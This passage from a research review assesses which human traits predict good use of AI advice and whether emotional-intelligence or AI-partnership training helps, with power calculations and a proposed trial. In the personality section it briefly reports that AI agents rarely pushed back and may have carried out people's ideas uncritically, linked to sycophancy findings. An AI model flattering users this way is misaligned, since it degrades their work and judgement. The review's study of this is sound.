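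Mizrak and colleagues' test comes closer to measuring advice discrimination than most work on individual abilities, but it has weaknesses. A single general factor accounted for much of the variation in scores, so the test may largely measure how well people reason in any written scenario. The researchers also predicted how features of the scenarios, such as time pressure and confident but wrong advice, would affect people's answers, and several of these predictions failed. They measured decision quality at the same time as everything else, so their results cannot show whether the test predicts later performance.

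Need for cognition is psychologists' term for the enjoyment of effortful thinking, which is different from the ability to reason well. It has not consistently predicted good use of AI. It might lead people to read explanations carefully and question weak advice, and Cau and Spano cite earlier studies in which people with more of it did better with some AI systems. In their own experiment, people with a high need for cognition thought more highly of their performance and felt better about it, but they were no more accurate. In Küper and colleagues' study of dermatologists, need for cognition predicted neither trust nor reliance.

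Actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to take evidence against one's own view seriously, has a better record. Participants in Cau and Spano's experiment who scored high on it made more accurate predictions, agreed with the AI more, and rejected less of its correct advice. This helps when the AI is good, but it could come from a general willingness to change one's mind, which would lead people to accept a bad AI's wrong advice just as readily.

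Cau and Spano also found that most people overestimated their own accuracy. In a preliminary study of 128 people, 90.6% were overconfident and only 0.8% were underconfident. Each person's label is uncertain because it rests on 20 predictions, and chance alone can easily shift a score by ten percentage points. But chance would produce about as many underconfident people as overconfident ones, so the imbalance across the group is convincing.

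### Personality and matching people with AI

Personality could affect how well people work with AI in general, or only how well they work with certain kinds of AI. *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2026) tested both possibilities with 1,258 people. Participants answered a ten-question survey on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each then worked with an AI agent for 40 minutes to create online advertisements for a think tank. The researchers had instructed the agent to behave as if it were high or low on each trait, with the level chosen at random. Other people later rated the advertisements.

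More open people produced better text, and more extraverted people produced worse text. Conscientious and agreeable people reported better teamwork, but these traits were not associated with better text. Instructing the AI to be conscientious led to worse text, while instructing it to be extraverted led to better text.

The three pairings with the clearest effects on overall quality all reduced it, although the paper's title emphasises improvement. Extraverted people did worst with a conscientious AI. Conscientious people did worse with an agreeable AI, and neurotic people did worse with a conscientious one. Ju and Aral suggest that in each case the AI carried out the person's ideas without questioning them. This would fit what other researchers have found about flattery, but Ju and Aral have only slight evidence for it. The AI pushed back in fewer than 1% of its messages, whatever its instructions.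 With conscientious people, for example, an agreeable AI pushed back in 0.3% of its messages and a less agreeable one in 0.4%.

The researchers then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them nearly five million times. Better-rated advertisements attracted more clicks, so the ratings were relevant outside the laboratory. Advertisements made by neurotic people paired with a neurotic AI attracted more clicks than their quality would predict, for reasons nobody has yet explained.

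Ju and Aral randomly assigned the AI's instructions, which makes the effects of those instructions fairly credible, but they could only measure participants' personalities, not change them. They examined 25 combinations of human and AI traits, so the results for particular pairings need replication before anyone builds products around them. The experiment used creative work, in which the AI's suggestions were not right or wrong, so it can't show whether any personality makes people better at judging advice.

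### The predictors ranked

The table ranks the predictors from strongest evidence to weakest, based on whether researchers measured the ability separately from the outcome, how large the studies were, whether other studies agree, and how closely the outcome resembled judging advice.

| Predictor | Study | Sample | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated self-confidence | Caplin and colleagues | 732 adults | Gain in accuracy from AI | 20% larger gain per standard deviation |
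| | Martin | 227 radiologists | Gain in accuracy from AI | 0.49 points more per standard deviation |
| Subject expertise | Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects fixed | 17% for beginners, 57% for advanced programmers |
| Reasoning and working memory | Mizrak and colleagues | 780 employed adults | Score for judging AI advice | Positive, and generally stronger than for self-reports about AI |
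| Recognising emotions | Weidmann and colleagues | 249 team leaders | Success leading AI agents | Correlation of 0.37, or 0.24 after controlling for fluid intelligence |
| Theory of mind in messages | Riedl and Weidmann | 667 adults | Ability with AI beyond solo ability | Correlation of 0.22 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Cau and Spano | 159 adults | Accuracy and under-reliance | Higher accuracy, less under-reliance |
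| Personality | Ju and Aral | 1,258 adults | Quality of advertisements | Mixed, and dependent on the AI's instructions |
| AI literacy | Cau and Spano | 159 adults | Self-assessment | Higher self-ratings, with no reported gain in accuracy |
| Need for cognition | Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Trust and reliance | None detected |

Expertise would rank first for catching an AI's errors alone, but the studies that measured it directly were small. Emotion recognition ranks above theory of mind, despite its smaller sample, because participants took the emotion test before they worked with any AI.

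Many of these abilities overlap, as reasoning and emotional ability do, so their effects can't be added together. To separate the effects, researchers would have to measure several abilities in the same people, then give those people a mix of right and wrong advice. The researchers might find that recognising emotions helps people get useful information from an AI but doesn't help them notice when the information is false.

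## Whether training improves how people work with AI

People who recognised emotions well were somewhat better at leading teams of AI agents, so teaching emotional skills might make people better at working with AI. This would require training to improve emotional skills and those improvements to help people when they use AI. Researchers have often tested whether training improves emotional skills, but they have hardly tested whether the improvements help people use AI. Other experiments have taught people how to use AI without training their emotional skills.

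### Whether training raises emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence courses consist mostly of lectures, group discussions and exercises such as role play. *Training emotional competencies at the workplace* (Mehler, Balint and colleagues, 2024) pooled 50 studies of courses for employees, most of them in emotional intelligence and a few in empathy or regulating emotions. The average course took 19 hours, spread over about three months.

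Earlier meta-analyses by Hodzic and colleagues (2018) and by Mattingly and Kraiger (2019), in *Can emotional intelligence be trained?*, covered adults more generally. The newest is a doctoral dissertation by Asiedu (2025), *Promoting Emotional Intelligence among University Students*. All four give their results in standard deviations:

| Meta-analysis | Participants | Studies | Effect of training |
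|---|---|---|---|
| Hodzic and colleagues | Healthy adults | 24 | 0.51 (before and after) |
| Mattingly and Kraiger | Adults | 58 | 0.61 (before and after), 0.45 (against a comparison group) |
| Mehler and colleagues | Employees | 50 | 0.44 (before and after), 0.47 (against a comparison group) |
| Asiedu | University students | 39 | 0.23 (without outliers) |

An effect of 0.47 means the average person who took a course scored higher than about 68% of the people who didn't. With an effect of 0.23, the figure is about 59%.

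In Mehler and colleagues' analysis, the gain from training was about as large when measured against a comparison group as when measured from before to after. People without training therefore can't have improved much, which suggests that seeing the questions a second time does little to raise scores.

Most of the other problems with these studies would make training look better than it is. Only 6 of the 50 studies in Mehler and colleagues' review assigned people to training at random, and only 7 used an ability test. In 34 of the 50, people rated themselves. People who have just spent 19 hours learning about emotions have a reason to report handling them better, whether or not they do. Mehler and colleagues found no significant difference between the results of ability tests and self-ratings, but seven studies with ability tests are too few to rule one out.

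Studies with disappointing results also seem to go unpublished. Mattingly and Kraiger found larger effects in published studies than in dissertations, and Mehler and colleagues found signs of publication bias in their own data. Estimates based on few studies can be far too high. A meta-analysis by Molero and colleagues, listed in Asiedu's overview of earlier work, put the effect on university students at 0.77, based on three studies. Asiedu's own estimate for the same population, based on 39 studies, is less than a third of that.

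The effects of courses also vary widely. Mehler and colleagues calculated that the true effect of a new course, compared with no training, could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.34 to 1.29. The five studies of teachers found almost no effect (0.04), while the average for health professionals was 0.61. However, the overall differences between professions could be due to chance. Longer courses did no better than shorter ones.

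Part of the variation may come from disagreement about what to teach. Asiedu compared the theory behind each course, its content, and the test researchers used to evaluate it, and found that the three matched in only 35% of cases. Much of the teaching was not specific to emotional intelligence. A course might teach mindfulness or stress management, then measure success with a questionnaire about understanding other people.

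The gains seem to last for at least some months. In the eleven studies in Mehler and colleagues' review that tested people again later, scores were 0.60 above their starting level at the end of the course and 0.97 above it at the follow-up. Mehler and colleagues conclude that emotional skills don't keep developing without further support, but their figures show scores still rising after the courses ended. These are before-and-after comparisons in a small and very mixed set of studies, so they are weak evidence of continued improvement, but they give no sign that the gains fade quickly. *Emotional intelligence training in organizations* (Cherniss, 2026), a survey of more than 50 evaluations, also reports that some changes lasted six months or more.

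A realistic estimate is therefore that a good course raises measured emotional intelligence by between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation. What the higher score is worth is a separate matter, and reviews of it are often unreliable. Davis and Mahoney (2026), in *A meta-synthesis of emotional intelligence research*, assessed 73 reviews of how emotional intelligence relates to outcomes such as health and job performance. They rated 59 of them as low or unacceptable in quality, and found that 97% made claims about its importance that went beyond the evidence. (They left out reviews of training, so their verdict doesn't apply to the four meta-analyses in the table.)

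### Training for stress

One recent trial had a stronger design than most and measured what people did. In *Emotional intelligence training improves stress regulation and performance in high-stress occupations*, King, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 35 soldiers to 15 hours of training in recognising, understanding and regulating emotions, and another 31 to training in something else. All of them then went through intense simulated combat.

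The soldiers with emotional training showed lower biological signs of stress and remembered more details that mattered to their mission. Their shooting accuracy was 94.1%, against 51.6% in the other group. These figures may be shares of soldiers who met a standard rather than shares of shots on target, since 32 out of 34 is 94.1% and 16 out of 31 is 51.6%. Either way, the difference is far larger than the usual effects of such training. The trial had only 66 people and needs repeating before anybody relies on the size of that difference.

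It is also unclear which part of the training helped. According to HR Daily's *Research backs benefits of emotional intelligence training*, the Australian Special Forces soldiers practised naming their emotions but also learned breathing techniques. Slower breathing might steady a person's aim without improving their emotional understanding.

The trial did not involve AI, but it suggests where emotional training would be most likely to help people who use AI. Gino, Schweitzer and a colleague found that anxious people sought more advice and failed to tell good advice from bad. If training keeps people calm, it might help them judge an AI's advice in an emergency room or a control centre, but make little difference to someone planning a holiday.

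People may need less than a full course of emotional training. In Yip and Côté's experiment, telling people where their anxiety came from had much the same effect as high emotional ability. A one-sentence reminder takes much less time than 15 hours of instruction, so any test of emotional training for AI users should compare the training with one.

### Practising on a language model

People can also practise emotional skills with language models. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), Ryan Louie and colleagues randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with a simulated patient, with or without AI feedback. Those who received feedback asked more questions and reflected more of what the patient had said, with gains of 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations. Those who only practised did not improve on these skills, and their expressions of empathy worsened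 by about half a standard deviation.

In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), by Aakriti Kumar and colleagues, participants tried to comfort a language model playing someone with troubles at home or at work. Brief, personal feedback from an AI coach moved their messages closer to accepted standards of empathic communication than a video lesson did.

These exercises are short and cheap, which would make a large trial easier to run. But they teach people what to write to someone in distress, and a person can learn to write "that sounds really hard" without getting better at noticing their own anxiety or reading other people. The trainees also had to rely on the AI's feedback about what counts as a good reply, and neither experiment tested whether they could tell when that feedback was wrong.

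### Whether emotional training carries over to AI

Nobody seems to have trained people's emotional intelligence and then measured how well they judged an AI's advice. The closest attempt is a master's thesis from Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan, *Bridging Minds and Machines* (2025), by Abil, Tynybayeva and colleagues. Its subtitle calls emotional intelligence a "mediator" of collaboration between people and AI, but its training programme did not teach emotional intelligence.

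22 engineering students learned four ways of writing instructions for a chatbot: being clear, giving the AI a role, refining the answer in several rounds, and expressing emotion, which meant adding requests such as "Make it inspiring". They used the techniques to create a poster for their degree programme. Before and after the session, they rated how effective each technique was at producing creative answers.

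The share of students who gave emotional instructions a top rating rose from 29.2% to 54.2%, but the average rating was 2.91 both before and after. The percentages also correspond to 7 and 13 people out of 24, although 22 took part. There was no comparison group, and students are likely to rate a technique more highly just after hearing two presenters recommend it. The study did not measure whether the AI's answers were right.

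Another part of the thesis did measure emotional intelligence. About 40 marketing specialists took a test with 11 scores and rated how creative they found AI's answers. Abil and colleagues report that people who expressed emotions more readily found the answers significantly more creative (p = 0.047), but their table gives p = 0.094 for the same comparison. A test that counts differences in only one direction would give the smaller figure, which is half the larger. If the 11 scores were independent, there would be roughly a two in three chance of at least one p-value of 0.094 or lower by luck alone.

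The thesis also describes an experiment with two marketing specialists. The one with the higher emotional intelligence score produced better work at first and slightly worse work after learning the techniques, while the other improved. With only one person at each level of emotional intelligence, any other difference between the two could have produced this result.

### How large the benefit could be

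Without a direct test, it is still possible to estimate how much emotional training could help, by multiplying the effect of training on skill by the effect of skill on performance:

expected gain = gain in emotional skill × effect of that skill on performance

Weidmann and colleagues found that the ability to recognise emotions correlated at 0.24 with success in leading AI agents, after they controlled for fluid intelligence. If the correlation is entirely causal, a course that raises this ability by 0.5 standard deviations would raise performance by 0.12 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.24).

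That is a small gain. In that study, one standard deviation of leadership skill corresponded to about 21 percentage points in the share of puzzles solved, so a gain of 0.12 standard deviations would correspond to between two and three percentage points.

Small effects need large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level of significance, a trial needs about this many people in each group:

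people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

For a difference of 0.12, this comes to about 1,100 people per group, or 2,200 in all. Less generous assumptions raise the number quickly:

| Gain in emotional skill | Effect of skill on performance | Expected gain in performance | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 1,100 |
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2,500 |
| 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 5,200 |
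| 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 11,600 |

Asiedu's estimate for students is 0.23, and Weidmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 when they controlled for how well people solved the puzzles alone.

Even the lowest row may be optimistic. People who recognise emotions well might work better with AI only because they are more attentive, in which case teaching others to recognise emotions would not improve their work with AI. A course can also raise test scores by making people familiar with the type of question, without changing how they behave in conversation. The arithmetic also doesn't apply to telling right advice from wrong, because the 0.24 correlation concerns success at getting information from AI agents, and no equivalent figure exists for judging advice.

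The estimate could be too low for people under stress. It uses a correlation from people working in ordinary conditions, and the soldiers' results suggest that emotional training may matter more under high pressure.

### A field experiment with retail employees

Training people to use AI does not rely on the uncertain link between emotional skill and performance. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Farach, Cambon and colleagues at Microsoft tested two kinds of help on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom used Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

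For the first task, the employees worked in pairs to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could work however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan, and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

For the second task, each employee worked alone on a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. Those who had worked freely on the first task received ordinary training in Copilot's features. Those who had followed the protocol received "partnership training", which encouraged them to treat AI as a thought partner or a smart intern instead of a search engine, and had them practise refining its answers over several rounds. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the documents.

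| | Free use, then ordinary training | Protocol, then partnership training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score for the plan (out of 22) | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Individuals who produced a response | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score for the response (out of 20) | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Perfect scores, among responses produced | 62% | 77% |
| Perfect scores, among everyone assigned | 39% | 35% |

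Plans from the protocol pairs were clearly worse, though it is hard to say how much of the difference the protocol caused. The plans were also much shorter (454 words against 740), and the AI grader tended to favour longer documents. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from about 5.0 points to 3.3.

Many pairs assigned the protocol also couldn't carry it out. Of the 62 whose plans and survey answers allowed a check, 23 couldn't meet at the same time. But the 22 that met and used Copilot together as intended averaged 12.5, compared with 17.2 for pairs who worked freely.

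The pairs who worked freely all worked in the morning, and the protocol pairs all worked in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues point out that ordinary afternoon tiredness is far too weak to explain the result. But a technical problem that affected everyone that afternoon would be indistinguishable from an effect of the protocol.

The evidence for partnership training is weaker. The difference in average scores was not statistically significant, partly because 68% of all responses received full marks, which left little room for improvement. After seeing the scores, Farach and colleagues decided to compare how many responses received full marks, and found a significant difference in favour of partnership training.

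It also leaves out the people who handed in nothing, and there were more of them in the partnership group. When they are included, as in the last row of the table, the advantage disappears. Some may have given up because the earlier protocol had frustrated them, not because of the partnership training. Farach and colleagues calculate that the training could have lowered the share of perfect responses by 10 percentage points or raised it by 31, depending on what the missing people would have written.

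Partnership training also seemed to make people keener to explore and experiment with AI. But these employees had started the second task with less favourable beliefs than the others, apparently because of the protocol. After adjusting for that, the researchers found no significant differences in belief, so the training may only have restored the beliefs people had held that morning.

None of this shows whether people became better at judging what Copilot gave them. The tasks had no answer key, and the AI grader gave full marks to two-thirds of responses, so it was unlikely to detect a false claim. Human graders gave an average score of 11.8 on the individual task, well below the AI's 17.3. The researchers could have tested people's judgment by planting an error in the material, such as a wrong figure for AI's energy use, and counting how many people passed it on.

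It is hard to predict whether partnership training would raise or lower that count. People who think of an AI as an intern may check its work, while those who think of it as a partner may be more willing to agree with it.

### Training for teamwork with AI agents

Some training treats working with an AI as a form of teamwork with its own skills. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) examines whether people can learn those skills efficiently.

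Early guidance appears to change how people work with an agent more reliably than it changes their results. In *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024) report two pilot studies that used an open-ended design challenge. They compared players who received early guidance on using the AI's help with players who learned at their own pace. The guided players worked with the AI much more robustly but did no better at the task.

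*Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, used an unfamiliar logistics task. Guidance again led to more robust teamwork, and this time the guided teams also tended to score higher.

Closer teamwork with an agent helps when the agent is right, but if the agent has misunderstood the task, a person trained to involve it at every stage may do worse than one who ignores it. To test this, researchers would have to give some of the trained teams an agent that makes mistakes.

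### Training aimed at reliance

Two experiments examined whether people relied on AI appropriately after training. In the first, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju studied 249 people who answered logic questions with an AI's advice. People who overestimated their own performance tended to reject advice they should have taken. A tutorial corrected this overestimate and led them to rely on the AI more appropriately.

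The same tutorial may have harmed people who had underestimated themselves. Their reliance on the AI became less appropriate, probably because the tutorial changed how much people trusted themselves relative to the AI. That change helps people who started out too sure of their own answers but can mislead others. It could happen without either group getting better at recognising a wrong answer.

In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), Gaole He, Abri Bharos and Ujwal Gadiraju tried to teach people when to trust an AI by having them "debug" it, examining its performance critically. Among 234 participants, the exercise did not help people rely on the AI more appropriately. They relied on it less afterwards, perhaps because they had seen its weaknesses early.

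Li and colleagues' warnings about badly calibrated confidence had a similar effect. Teaching people that an AI makes mistakes gives them a reason to doubt every answer, unless they also learn what the mistakes look like.

General education about AI could face the same difficulty. Haritz and colleagues argue that schools should make calibrated trust an explicit goal when they teach machine learning. In one of their examples, pupils sort animal picture cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a tree, and then write them as a program. This would give pupils a much better idea of how a simple system reaches its answers. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities, which found that most only have pupils use a finished system or press its buttons.

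Haritz and colleagues present a teaching framework but report no trial of it. They cite evidence that AI literacy tends to lower trust in systems whose workings people can't see, which would make people less ready to follow those systems' advice. A pupil who understands how a decision tree sorts animals still has little basis for judging whether a chatbot's plausible date for a treaty is correct.

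Twenty hours of AI training did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial from planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

The most promising evidence comes from exercises that give people feedback on individual answers, such as the confidence exercise in *Are You Really Sure?*. That exercise helps only if the AI's own confidence is informative. Researchers could next have people judge many pieces of real AI advice and tell them after each one whether they were right. If the AI's errors follow a pattern, such as inventing sources for obscure topics, people could learn to recognise it.

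### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to one of three courses of equal length:

- Emotional training would teach people to name their feelings, work out what caused them and set aside those that have nothing to do with the decision.
- Reliance training would have people judge right and wrong AI advice, with feedback on each case.
- An active control course would teach something equally engaging but unrelated, such as giving presentations.

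The control course matters because any training may make people try harder afterwards or feel that they ought to have improved. King and colleagues' study of soldiers included such a control.

Participants would take an ability test of emotional intelligence and a reasoning test before the course, then repeat the emotional intelligence test afterwards. If the emotional training didn't raise scores on that test, finding no effect on reliance wouldn't show whether emotional intelligence matters. Participants would then answer questions with an AI's advice, half of them after something unrelated had made them anxious.

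The researchers would also have to set the AI's accuracy at random, independently of the training and of people's first answers. Otherwise, a course that only makes people more cautious could look like a success or a failure depending on the AI. Suppose that before a course, people follow 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice when they disagree with an AI. Afterwards they follow 62% and 38%, which is more cautious but no more discriminating:

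| Disagreements in which the AI is right | Correct final answers before the course | Correct final answers after the course |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72 | 62 |
| 30 of 100 | 52 | 62 |

The course only makes people harder to persuade, so it appears to do harm when they use the better AI and to make them wiser when they use the worse one. Measuring sensitivity and bias separately would show the actual effect.

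Comparing calm and anxious participants would show whether emotional training improves judgement in general or only protects it from irrelevant feelings. Comparing emotional training with reliance training would show whether emotional skill is worth teaching for this purpose, given that people could practise with the AI for the same number of hours instead.

Studies should also test participants with a second, unfamiliar AI, and test them again after some months. Someone who has learned the faults of one system may be no better at working with another, and companies replace their models often. Emotional training might carry over better, because knowing one's own moods doesn't depend on which AI one uses.

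Researchers have compared several courses in this way before, but on a much smaller scale. *The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2023) describes an experiment in which 30 teams received coordination training, trust calibration training, or a control course. An experiment with ten teams per course could reliably detect only very large effects, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

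The main obstacle is the sample size required. Detecting an improvement of 0.12 standard deviations takes about 1,100 people per group if researchers can measure each person's sensitivity perfectly, and about 2,200 if half the variation in their measurements is random error. Training 2,200 people for fifteen hours each would take 33,000 hours of participants' time for each course.

A smaller trial could start with anxious people, who are most likely to benefit. If emotional training raised their sensitivity by 0.3 standard deviations, about 350 people per group would be enough to detect it, even with such rough measurements. A fourth group could skip the course and read only a sentence explaining where their anxiety came from. If that group did as well as those who took the course, designers could show the sentence on the screen, and people wouldn't need the 15-hour course.
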